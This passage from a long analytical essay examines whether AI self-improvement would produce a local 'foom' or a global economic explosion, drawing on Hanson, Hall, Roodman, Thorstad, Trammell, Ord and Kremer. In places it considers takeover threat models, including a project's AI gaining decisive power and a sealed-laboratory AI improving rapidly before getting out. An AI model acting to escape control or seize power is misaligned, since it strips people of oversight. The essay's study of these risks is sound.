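Hall concluded that such an AI would do far better working as an accountant. It could spend its salary on new hardware every year and get the full benefit of Moore's law, to which its own research would have added only one part in 30,000. He expected that an AI could put about 10% of its resources into improving itself, roughly the profit a business could reinvest. But he found that trade is still better if the AI reinvests everything, and if the field needs only 300 researchers to make the same progress.

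Hall argued that the break-even point would move even though an AI might trade until it was large enough to work alone. Once human-level AI costs less than a human researcher, other people will hire it too, and the market's products will improve faster. By the time an AI gets better at building chips, Intel will have improved as well.

This argument is very strong against a lone program but weaker against a company. By Hall's count, 30,000 copies would match the entire field, and a million would outnumber it 33 to one, though duplicated effort would reduce the advantage. His conclusion then depends on rivals improving too. If they run comparable AIs in similar numbers, the company is still better off trading, but it might not be if it had a million copies to itself for a year.

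Hall also proposed an upper limit for the whole field by imagining that all 30,000 researchers resign and spend their salaries on servers that run 30,000 AIs in their place. Cheaper computing would enlarge this staff at the pace of Moore's law, and Hall assumed that better software would add the same again. After ten years the AIs would be equivalent to about five billion people, a 3.3-fold increase each year, or a doubling every seven months.

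The limit is less firm than it seems because it depends on the example's assumptions. The workforce doubles twice for each doubling of software efficiency, which in effect assumes returns to research of 0.5. With returns of 0.7, the workforce would grow more than sevenfold a year, and with returns of 1 or above, its growth would keep accelerating. Hall also assumed that spending would stay at the level of the old salaries, but Epoch AI estimated that AI computing power is doubling every seven months, which already equals Hall's limit without any gains in software.

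### Slow growth, fast growth

Neither Hanson nor Hall has ruled out an explosion of the whole economy. Ten years before the debate with Yudkowsky, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson had worked out what one would require. His model has three parts:

- Investors want a return equal to the rate at which they discount the future, p, plus the growth of consumption per person, g.
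- They receive only a fraction i of the total return A on an investment, because other people benefit too, for example by copying it.
- The economy grows at the total return times s, the fraction of capital that people use to make more capital.

Total growth is g plus population growth n. Putting the three together gives

total growth = s · (p − n) / (i − s)

For 1995, Hanson used a discount rate of 3%, population growth of 1.4% and, somewhat arbitrarily, a value of 0.5 for i. With s at 0.34, the formula gives growth of 3.4% a year. As s approaches i, the denominator shrinks towards zero, so growth rises to 14% a year when s is 0.45 and 78% when s is 0.49.

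He therefore described two modes. In the slow mode, where s is well below i, better technology mostly leads people to invest more, and growth barely changes. In the fast mode, investment has almost no room left to rise, so better technology speeds up growth instead. Hanson estimated that s had risen from 13% of i in 1750 to 68% in 1995, and extending that trend gave him a singularity around 2150. He acknowledged that the 1750 estimate was very crude, so the date is little more than an illustration.

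Whether a technology can bring on the fast mode sooner depends on how much it improves the worst investment that anyone still makes. A few very profitable projects aren't enough, because investors use up the extra profit racing to be first. The technology has to raise the productivity of almost every kind of capital, so on this account an economic explosion is global almost by definition. Even nearly free electricity would do little at first, since most of what customers pay for is delivery.

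The model also requires i to be below 1, which means that investments on balance benefit people who didn't make them. Hanson's global explosion therefore depends on leaks, which could prevent a local foom. If every firm behaved like UberTool and captured the full value of its ideas, i would be 1, and the economy would have to invest nearly everything it had to reach the fast mode.

### Eras of growth and an economy of emulations

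Hanson also looked to history for evidence of a faster mode of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he began in 1998, he adapted economist Brad De Long's history of world output. The December 2000 version divides two million years into three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. Output grew by a factor of a few hundred in each period, and about a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the pattern continued, a new era might begin within a century, and output would then double about every 55 days, a hundredth of today's fifteen-year doubling time.

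Two earlier transitions are very little evidence, and Hanson's forecasts have changed over time. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message he posted in June 1998, he expected a doubling time between one month and four years, perhaps within 50 years. In *A City Is A Village Of Villages*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, he forecast that the economy would double every week to month. The critical essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a still later forecast, in which a transition lasting about a decade, sometime in the next few centuries, leads to doublings every few months or faster. All of these growth rates would be astonishing. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in ten months.

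Hanson's favourite candidate for the next era is the brain emulation, or em, a computer copy of a person's brain that is detailed enough to do that person's job. An economy of ems could grow quickly because adding a worker would take another computer and a copy of the software, whereas a human worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. Ems would also need little space and could meet without travelling. Hanson estimated that they might live in communities of about a trillion, compared with about a million in a typical metropolitan area today.

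Hanson conceded that the first team to get an emulation working might make a sudden leap, because an emulation that almost works isn't very useful. He distinguished this leap, which would come from moving existing human intelligence into machines, from one in which a machine invents its way to superintelligence.

### The feedback that stopped

David Roodman found acceleration in the same history without dividing it into eras. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for a charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, he estimated world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The larger the economy became, the faster it tended to double. He fitted a curve that lets the growth rate rise with the size of the economy and allows for random shocks such as plagues and wars. Half of the simulated histories starting from 2019 reach infinite output by 2047, give or take 16 years.

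Roodman didn't take the infinity literally, because new inventions need time to spread. But the feedback behind it comes from ordinary growth theory. His example starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which produce one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. In the next generation, four units go into each input, tripling it from 2 to 6. Output therefore rises ninefold (3 × 3), to 36. The following round multiplies output by 49.

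Standard models avoid this by assuming that labour and technology grow at steady rates regardless of output. For most of history, that assumption was wrong about labour. Better farming fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the last century or so, higher output has stopped speeding up population growth in most of the world, because people have fewer children as they grow richer. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by about half. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended the earlier trend and predicted, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

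World output has similarly departed from Roodman's curve since 1990, repeatedly coming in below what the curve predicts from earlier data. In the nineteenth century, output was well above the prediction for three readings in a row. The misses around the industrial revolution fit Hanson's picture of separate eras better than one smooth curve. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* leaves both explanations open, and the data for early periods are too poor to decide between them.

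AI could restore the lost link, because output could again buy more workers, in the form of chips and robots. Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the same funder, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, found that standard growth models typically predict explosive growth once capital can substitute very effectively for labour.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these predictions are very sensitive to α, the percentage by which output rises when machines of all kinds, including AI workers, increase by 1%. Output accelerates towards infinity if α is above 1, but if α is slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth stays finite.

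This is a good objection to the infinity, but growth could still be very fast. Suppose land and other scarce inputs keep α at 0.9, and technology improves by 1% a year. Growth then settles at 1% divided by 0.1, or 10% a year, and the economy doubles every seven years. The calculation also assumes technology improves at a fixed rate. If a larger economy makes more discoveries, as in Roodman's account, the feedback can pass the threshold even with α below 1.

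A global foom may take a while to start. Charles Jones's research equation underlies many models of an explosion. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he expects AI to be perhaps the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term.

### Is that a foom?

Yudkowsky regards an economic speed-up as a different thesis from an intelligence explosion. When Hanson presented Engelbart as a test case, Yudkowsky asked how Engelbart differed from "the two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred", by which he meant the first life and the human brain, not farming or industry. He drew the same distinction between feeding more inventors and rewriting the algorithms used for thinking. On his view, everything Hanson wrote about growth eras could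 be right without showing what happens when an AI rewrites itself.

He is right that either could happen without the other. An economy of ems might double every month even if no em were smarter than the person it was copied from. An AI in a sealed laboratory might become enormously more capable in three weeks without affecting world output until it got out.

Hall would put the two closer together. In *Singularity, part 5*, another of his Foresight Institute essays, he wrote that a scientist's IQ stays about the same for life, while science as a whole gets better at discovery because each new instrument or method spreads to many researchers. He expected a self-improving AI to resemble a scientific community that runs faster. Humanity would then follow the path it was already on, but sooner. Hall also quoted John von Neumann's suggestion that there is a critical level of complexity, below which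 machines can build only simpler machines and above which each generation can build something better. If that level exists, a community might be above it even if none of its members is, like Burtsev's pair of laboratories.

So a singularity, in the sense of an accelerating world economy, is a global foom in that its output feeds back into whatever produced it, and the same equations describe both. The consequences differ because the feedback runs through one actor in a local foom and through everyone in a singularity.

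| | Local foom | Global explosion |
|---|---|---|
| What goes back into the loop | One system's discoveries | The world's output and ideas |
| What happens to innovations | The project keeps them | They spread through trade and copying |
| Usual speed | Hours to months | Years of transition, then doublings every week to every few months |
| Who ends up with power | The project, or its AI | Nobody automatically, though owners of machines gain on people who live by their wages |
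| What outsiders can see beforehand | Perhaps nothing | Faster growth in ordinary statistics |

The entry on power needs qualifying because growth could still be uneven. Hall expected the price of labour to fall along with the price of computing, so growth could be spread evenly between countries but very unevenly between people. An early lead can also widen, as in Forethought's example of countries on the same accelerating curve. Hanson accepts that growth may be uneven, but denies that it could be so uneven that a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources would overtake the rest in weeks.

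A singularity in the world economy would give much more warning than a local foom. Suppose that the next doubling of world output takes fifteen years and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. Growth would visibly accelerate for 47 years before the first doubling that took less than a year, and for more than two and a half years after that before the first that took less than a month. Hanson's decade-long transition is shorter but still leaves time to notice. Noticing may not be enough, however, because once the economy doubles monthly, a parliament that takes a year to pass a law will be regulating an economy about 4,000 times as large as when it began.

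A global explosion wouldn't prevent a local one from following. A local explosion would be harder in that a project would have to outpace a world economy that was itself doubling every few months. But anyone who found a better design would have access to vastly more computing power.

### What Hanson has written since

After people urged him to reconsider foom in light of recent AI systems, Hanson wrote in *Foom Update*, a 2022 post on Overcoming Bias, that he still thought it possible but unlikely. The new systems had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He took both facts as weak evidence against one system improving itself until it is far ahead.

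The first observation is now out of date. Noah Smith's 2026 Noahpinion blog post, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes a METR study of Anthropic's internal progress. METR's researchers guessed that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration there, perhaps 80% of it. Smith cautions that the study relies on non-public data. Even if the guess is right, people at a large company still run the process, so it is far from a system that improves itself in isolation.

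*Foom Update* also raises a problem for Hanson's own case, though he didn't treat it as one. He noted that the new systems performed impressively on a wide range of tasks using fairly simple designs, basic algorithms and huge amounts of data. In 2014 he had argued that broad ability takes thousands of good modules, more than one project could invent. If training can produce many of those abilities at once, a project needs data and computing power rather than thousands of separate inventions, and a leading AI company already has both.

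He granted that design seemed to substantially influence how well the new systems performed, but doubted that the influence was larger than in earlier AI. He has since largely turned to other subjects. Most of Hanson's (2026) posts from September and October concern what he calls cultural drift, the worry that societies change their values without any process that weeds out harmful changes. A post of 25 September on AI, "Don't Other AIs", opens with the human habit of treating outsiders as alien.

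## The view that self-improvement slows or stays finite at every size

Hanson doubts that one project could out-invent the world, but he expects the world economy to accelerate. Other critics doubt that it will. If they are right, the size of the self-improving system matters little, because the same obstacles would slow a program, a company or the whole economy.

### Thorstad's case against the growth assumption

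*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), first circulated as a working paper in 2022, gives the fullest philosophical version of this criticism. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a meaningful idea and that AI may come close to the human level. He doubts that its intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. He argues that such growth would be so unusual that nobody should expect it without very strong evidence.

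One of Thorstad's reasons is the fishing-out effect, in which the easy discoveries run out and later ones take more research. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law between 1971 and 2014, but by the end this took eighteen times as much research. AI systems doing research might handle a huge stock of existing knowledge better than people do. But Thorstad points out that they would face the same shortage of easy discoveries, because it comes from the problem rather than the researcher.

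He is right about that, but it doesn't settle whether growth explodes. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times over those 43 years, while the research effort behind them doubled just over four times. That puts returns to research at about five, far above the threshold of 1. If better chips had also increased the supply of chip researchers, as they might once AI does the research, progress would have accelerated despite the fishing-out effect.

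*From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes a similar comparison in terms of time. Effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) has been growing about tenfold a year. A little over a year of that growth would be enough to run eighteen times as many AI researchers at the same cost. This slightly underestimates the time needed, because some of the growth comes from spending more on chips.

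Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't improve the rest, the algorithm becomes only ten times faster. New hardware needs mines, factories and power plants, and he thinks it implausible that all of them could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. Physics sets limits too, since the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. A system's size makes some difference, because a country can build factories that a company can't, but it doesn't remove the physical limits. Davidson and colleagues reply that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. This is a good reply when the bottleneck is work that only people can do, but a poor one when it is a physical process that takes a fixed time.

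Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would say computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. He invites defenders of the singularity to name a measure that has improved exponentially.

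The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they seem. Ord explains that Elo ratings are the logarithm of a player's underlying strength, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Neither scale is obviously the right one. METR's time horizon is now a possible answer to Thorstad's challenge. It measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete by how long they take humans, and it has grown exponentially or perhaps faster, though Ord doubts that it tracks intelligence in general.

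### What Chalmers and Bostrom had to show

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2010 that AI slightly above the human level would soon lead to AI far above it. His argument requires that when a machine gets smarter by some percentage, its ability to design the next machine improves by at least as much. As evidence he offered Alan Turing, who in Chalmers's view was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet helped to create the computer. Thorstad objects that this is one case from the start of the field, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. The example also compares Turing's skill at design with the intelligence of what he designed. The argument needs better design ability to produce machines that are themselves better at design, and it is doubtful that Turing's machines could design anything.

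In Bostrom's example for his formula, human developers alone would double a system's ability every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, its ability doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This result requires recalcitrance, the system's resistance to improvement, to keep falling as the system gets smarter. Bostrom based that assumption on Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort had produced its doublings.

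Thorstad replies that the effort rose eighteenfold and that more transistors don't mean proportionally more intelligence. The first point corrects Bostrom's figure but doesn't show that recalcitrance rose, because Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort needed for one more unit of ability, not for one more doubling. If we count transistors as the units, the effort needed for each one fell more than a hundred-thousandfold over the period. Thorstad's objection therefore depends mostly on the second point, that intelligence grows far more slowly than hardware.

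Even that point leaves the number of AI researchers free to grow with the supply of chips, whether or not each one gets smarter.

### Weaker explosions and identical researchers

Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson introduced their paper replying to critics like Thorstad in a forum post, *Rebooting the singularity*. They argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly describes the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but presents it as credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

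These replies rely on a weaker claim than the one Thorstad attacks. An AI that became a hundred times better at research within six months and then levelled off would not show the sustained acceleration he argues against, but it could still get far ahead of every rival, which is what matters for foom.

A commenter on the post questioned whether doubling the computing doubles the research, since copies of one AI are identical, unlike human colleagues. Kirk-Giannini answered with an imaginary researcher called Ava, arguing that a laboratory that keeps hiring engineers must eventually accept weaker ones, whereas every copy of Ava is as good as the original and can then learn different things. The commenter granted that a few copies would raise output roughly in proportion, but thought a large company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory".

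### When researchers can't all work at once

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, built a related concern into a growth model for Epoch AI. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm add only one algorithm to the world's knowledge. The exponent λ in Jones's equation already allows for some duplication, but it still lets progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make research a thousand times faster.

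Trammell considers it implausible that engineers, however many, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. So he adds a ceiling on how much research effort a project can use at once. Tools for dividing up work and combining the results, which he calls parallelization technology, raise this ceiling. Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of AI agents is one example. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the ceiling has, but automation could reverse that.

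The outcome then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises:

| Improvement in parallelization technology | Result once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the supply of research effort | The usual models hold, and growth explodes if returns are high enough |
| Slower than the supply of research effort, but faster than the technological frontier | Growth still explodes, but more slowly |
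| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating |

Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of how much added research labor a project must be able to use for its growth to speed up. Suppose returns to research are 1.39 and better software has given the project a thousand times as many AI researchers as it had at the start. Ideas have also become harder to find, so the project needs about 145 times its original number of researchers to keep its percentage growth rate steady. Growth speeds up if the project can use the whole thousandfold increase, speeds up less if it can use a 400-fold increase, and stays exponential if it can use only a 145-fold increase.

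*The Singularity Has a Distribution* derives the same line for a project that moves AI researchers from capability work to safety or oversight. The project would turn a singularity into exponential growth if it had moved 47% of its researchers by the time its AI was ten times as capable as today's, and 85% by the time it was a thousand times as capable. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity. Researchers who only repeat one another's work would have the same effect as those who had moved.

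Trammell expects a ceiling partly because many calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more runs at once, but they don't make each run finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people because each new copy can start with everything the others know. He therefore thinks automation could raise the ceiling a great deal in one step. But copies share their blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make teams of AIs more varied in their thinking than human teams.

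AI could partly get around the ceiling by becoming smarter instead of more numerous. But in the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, growth eventually slows if the returns to either efficiency or capability are too low. Without efficiency gains, the number of AI researchers stays fixed, however smart each one becomes.

Nobody has properly measured how fast the ceiling rises, and researchers can't infer it from past growth in software efficiency. Trammell's model rules out an explosion on fixed inputs if algorithms have improved more slowly than research effort has grown, but leaves the question open if they have improved faster. To measure it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same amount of time to do the same task, such as training NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficiently. Researchers could then see at what group size additional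 agents start mainly to duplicate work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The experiment would have to separate this effect from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as research goes on.

A ceiling on how many AI researchers a laboratory can use would reduce the advantage of being large. In Jones's equation, more chips always bring faster progress, but a laboratory already past the ceiling would gain little from having ten times as many researchers. It would gain more from a better way of dividing the work, which a smaller rival might find first. Factories that copy themselves don't face this ceiling, so an industrial explosion remains possible even in the last of Trammell's cases.

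### Faster than exponential, but finite

Growth can also keep accelerating forever without reaching infinity. Ord thinks self-improvement is much more likely to produce this kind of growth than a true singularity, although the usual equation rules out such growth.

In that equation, if the power on A is above 1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by the same percentage. Each doubling then takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The equation therefore can't produce growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at all times.

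If progress is proportional to A·log(A), every doubling of A raises its growth rate by the same amount, not the same percentage. Each doubling still takes less time than the last, but these times no longer add up to a finite total. A squares itself at regular intervals. If it starts at 2 and squares itself once a year, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and reaches about 4.3 billion after five years.

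AI research might follow this pattern if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for instance because colleagues' discoveries help a little. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had done much to popularise the idea of a singularity, nevertheless preferred the same equation in 2003 because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that the pattern is fragile, since any fishing-out or duplication could disrupt it. He gives more weight to the fact that improvement comes in rounds.

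### Why the rounds have to shrink

An AI system can't use abilities it doesn't yet have to help build its successor, and a new version may take months to arrive. A smooth equation leaves out this delay, because it assumes that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. Ord compares the process to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. The noise gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to cross the gap.

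If every round of self-improvement takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A stays finite no matter how large the gains are. Under the smooth equation, progress proportional to A² would reach infinity in finite time, but if rounds have a fixed length, each one roughly squares A, which leaves it finite.

Under Ord's theorem, a singularity occurs exactly when infinitely many rounds of self-improvement take a finite total time and the system's capability eventually passes every level. Even enormous gains don't produce one if the rounds shorten too slowly, while small and even diminishing gains do if the rounds shorten quickly enough and the gains add up without limit.

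In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case in which AI researchers do all the work of doubling computer speeds and themselves run on the latest computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later found that the total time stays finite even if speeds grow only with the square of the number of rounds, but not if they grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

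| Speed of the researchers in each round | Length of the rounds | First ten rounds | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 24 months each | 20 years | Never finish |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, … | 24, 12, 8, 6 months, … | 5.9 years | Never finish |
| 1, 4, 9, 16, … | 24, 6, 2.7, 1.5 months, … | 3.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 24, 12, 6, 3 months, … | Just under 4 years | 4 years |

In the second row the rounds shrink towards zero, yet their total length still grows past any limit.

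Ord thinks it highly unlikely that rounds of self-improvement could become arbitrarily short in practice. On their own, the fastest loops, such as an AI agent rewriting the software around its own model, would soon run out of gains. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. AI might greatly shorten each of these steps, but each might still have a minimum duration.

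He therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research, then accelerates as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and it levels off as the AI approaches a ceiling. Chips, algorithms, training data or flaws in the first system might set that ceiling, which could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. *From AGI to ASI* mentions a more speculative barrier, the researcher Lerchner's hypothesis that AI trained mainly on human work can't discover fundamentally new concepts by computation alone. A system that included human scientists might get past that barrier, so whether it applies would depend on where we draw the system's boundary.

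A minimum round length still allows very rapid progress. Suppose each round improves a project's AI by 10%, and the rounds start at 13 weeks and shorten by 10% each time until they last one week. At the start, the AI improves by 46% a year. A little over two years later, it improves 142-fold a year and continues at that rate, with no singularity.

### What goes to infinity, and how anyone would know

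The choice of scale can change whether growth counts as faster than exponential, as with the chess ratings, but it has much less effect on whether growth is heading for infinity, because if a quantity rises without limit, so does its logarithm. Ord regards this as an advantage of asking about singularities, but some measures can reach infinity without much happening. If an AI's success rate on some kind of task rises to 100%, the average time before it makes a mistake becomes infinite, though the AI has only become perfectly reliable at that task. METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. Even infinite computing efficiency might not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because today's training methods may fail in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the answers.

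Observers also cannot tell from a period of accelerating growth that a singularity is coming. If an AI's measured ability rose by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the month after that and so on, it would be about 310 times as high after a year, but it would never become infinite. Ord suggests that regulators might require AI companies to report the length of their rounds, since a singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter.

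For foom, the speed of self-improvement before any ceiling matters much more than whether growth ever becomes infinite. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress, even if the shape of the curve did not change. Thorstad's example also ends with a tenfold speed-up, after engineers have sped up nine-tenths of the work.

A minimum length for each round of self-improvement, such as the time a training run takes, is a much bigger obstacle to a foom lasting hours than to one lasting months. To improve a thousandfold in one day, a system would need three eight-hour rounds that each brought a tenfold gain, or 73 rounds of about 20 minutes that each brought a 10% gain.

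## What isolated societies show about size and innovation

The end of the last ice age isolated human populations of different sizes, which allows a comparison nobody has made with self-improving AI systems. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Until about 1500, the people of each region had to rely almost entirely on their own inventions. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer used this separation to test whether larger populations innovate faster.

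### Five regions after the ice age

In Kremer's model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and a whole region can use each invention. The percentage growth rate of technology is therefore proportional to the region's population. Better technology lets the land feed more people, and the population grows until each person is as poor as before, an assumption that Kremer took from Thomas Malthus. A larger population then makes more inventions, which gives

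dN/dt = c · N²

Here N is population, and c combines how inventive each person is with how strongly population responds to better technology. This has the same form as the equation for an AI workforce that improves itself. Its solution is

N(t) = N<sub>0</sub> / (1 − cN<sub>0</sub>t)

The population becomes infinite after 1/(cN<sub>0</sub>) years, so a region that starts with half as many people takes twice as long to get there.

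Kremer assumed that every region started with about 0.031 people per square kilometre, so regions with more land started with more people. He then chose the value of c that reproduced the Old World's population density in 1500 and used it to predict the other regions' densities. The last column gives the blow-up time his figures imply for each region.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Density in the model | Time to blow-up in the model |
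|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) | 11,600 years |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 | 25,000 years |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 126,000 years |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 | 14 million years |
| Flinders Island | 0.00068 | 0 | 0.031 | 1.4 billion years |

Around 1500, the larger a landmass was, the more advanced its technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians also hunted and gathered, but with fewer kinds of tools. Flinders Island was empty because its inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

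The model's numbers are less reliable than this ranking. Its prediction for the Americas is about six times too low, though Kremer got much closer by assuming a larger starting population and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region. More seriously, the fitted model has the Old World's population becoming infinite only about 73 years after 1500, which makes its predictions very sensitive to small changes. Lowering c by 1% would reduce the predicted Old World density from 4.85 to 1.9 people per square kilometre.

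The ranking rests on only four or five cases. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would fall into this order one time in 24, or one time in 120 with Flinders Island included. These odds assume that every order was equally likely. But a larger landmass also has more climates and more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, and more than half of Australia is desert. The larger regions could therefore have developed more technology even if the number of inventors made no difference.

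Still, the comparison helps test an explanation that a single history of the world can't rule out. Population and technology rise together in Roodman's long-run growth curve, but both might have sped up over time for some other reason. If that were the whole explanation, isolated regions of different sizes should have advanced at the same pace, and they didn't.

Kremer's result applies only to regions without contact. He pointed out that Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), yet it can use technology invented by at least as many people. Even a little contact can spread technology. Ancient Britain fell behind the rest of Europe after the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, but immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC, so Britain didn't need a population large enough to invent either one.

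### How a small population can lose skills

In Kremer's basic equation, a small region's technology advances slowly but never declines. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that Tasmania's did decline. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools, while Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Seven thousand years ago, people at Rocky Cape in Tasmania left one bone tool for every three stone tools. Three thousand years later the ratio was one to fifteen, and soon afterwards bone tools disappeared. Stone tools improved slightly over the same period.

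Henrich's explanation starts with imperfect learning. Suppose that everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the last one. Most of them do worse than their model, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does much better. If m is how far the typical copy falls short, s is how widely the copies vary, and N is the number of learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

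s · (ln N + 0.577) − m

Skill improves only if N is above e<sup>m/s − 0.577</sup>. The harder a skill is to copy, the larger m is compared with s, and the more learners it takes to keep the skill alive:

| m/s | Learners needed to avoid losing the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 9 | about 4,600 |
| 11 | about 34,000 |

Henrich estimated that about 800 of Tasmania's roughly 4,000 people were effective learners of a typical skill, after excluding children, older people and whichever sex didn't practise it. By his formula, 800 learners can sustain skills with m/s up to about 7.3. They would gradually lose harder skills while continuing to improve at easier ones, which could explain why stone tools got better as bone tools vanished.

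He compared Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, where the climate is colder and people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps, using seven tools, and they also had bows, nets and sewn bark canoes. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north. A harsh climate therefore doesn't explain why Tasmanians had so few tools, though the comparison can't separate the effects of population size and contact.

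Population size affects progress much less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. In Kremer's model, inventions rise in proportion to population, so a thousand times as many people invent a thousand times as much. In Henrich's, the gain rises only with the logarithm of population size. Size matters most near the threshold, where it determines whether a group keeps a difficult skill.

### What the Tasmanian record supports

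Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the example and the model. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artefact archaeologists know Tasmanians definitely stopped making. These were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, all of which took more skill. If the population had become too small to sustain difficult skills, the baskets, canoes and shelters should have disappeared before the bone points.

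Henrich had suggested that Tasmanians lost more than bone tools. Some of these tools were probably used to make warm clothing, so the two may have disappeared together. Fish bones also vanish from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, although he acknowledged a rival theory that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) answered the critics but left Tasmania for a separate paper, writing that little in the theory depends on it. The contrast between Tasmania and the mainland is better evidence than the supposed decline within Tasmania, since Tasmanians may never have had many of the tools they lacked.

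The dispute over the model concerns who learns from whom. In simulations by Vaesen and colleagues, population size had no effect on skill when children learned only from a parent or when people copied whatever was most common. They cited fieldwork suggesting that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. Henrich and colleagues replied that people usually start with their parents and later copy someone better. Among the Aka of central Africa, boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters. In their equation, if learners copy the best person only a tenth of the time, skill changes at a tenth of the speed but the threshold stays the same. This is a good answer as long as people sometimes copy experts, which seems very likely.

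### Tool kits in the Pacific and elsewhere

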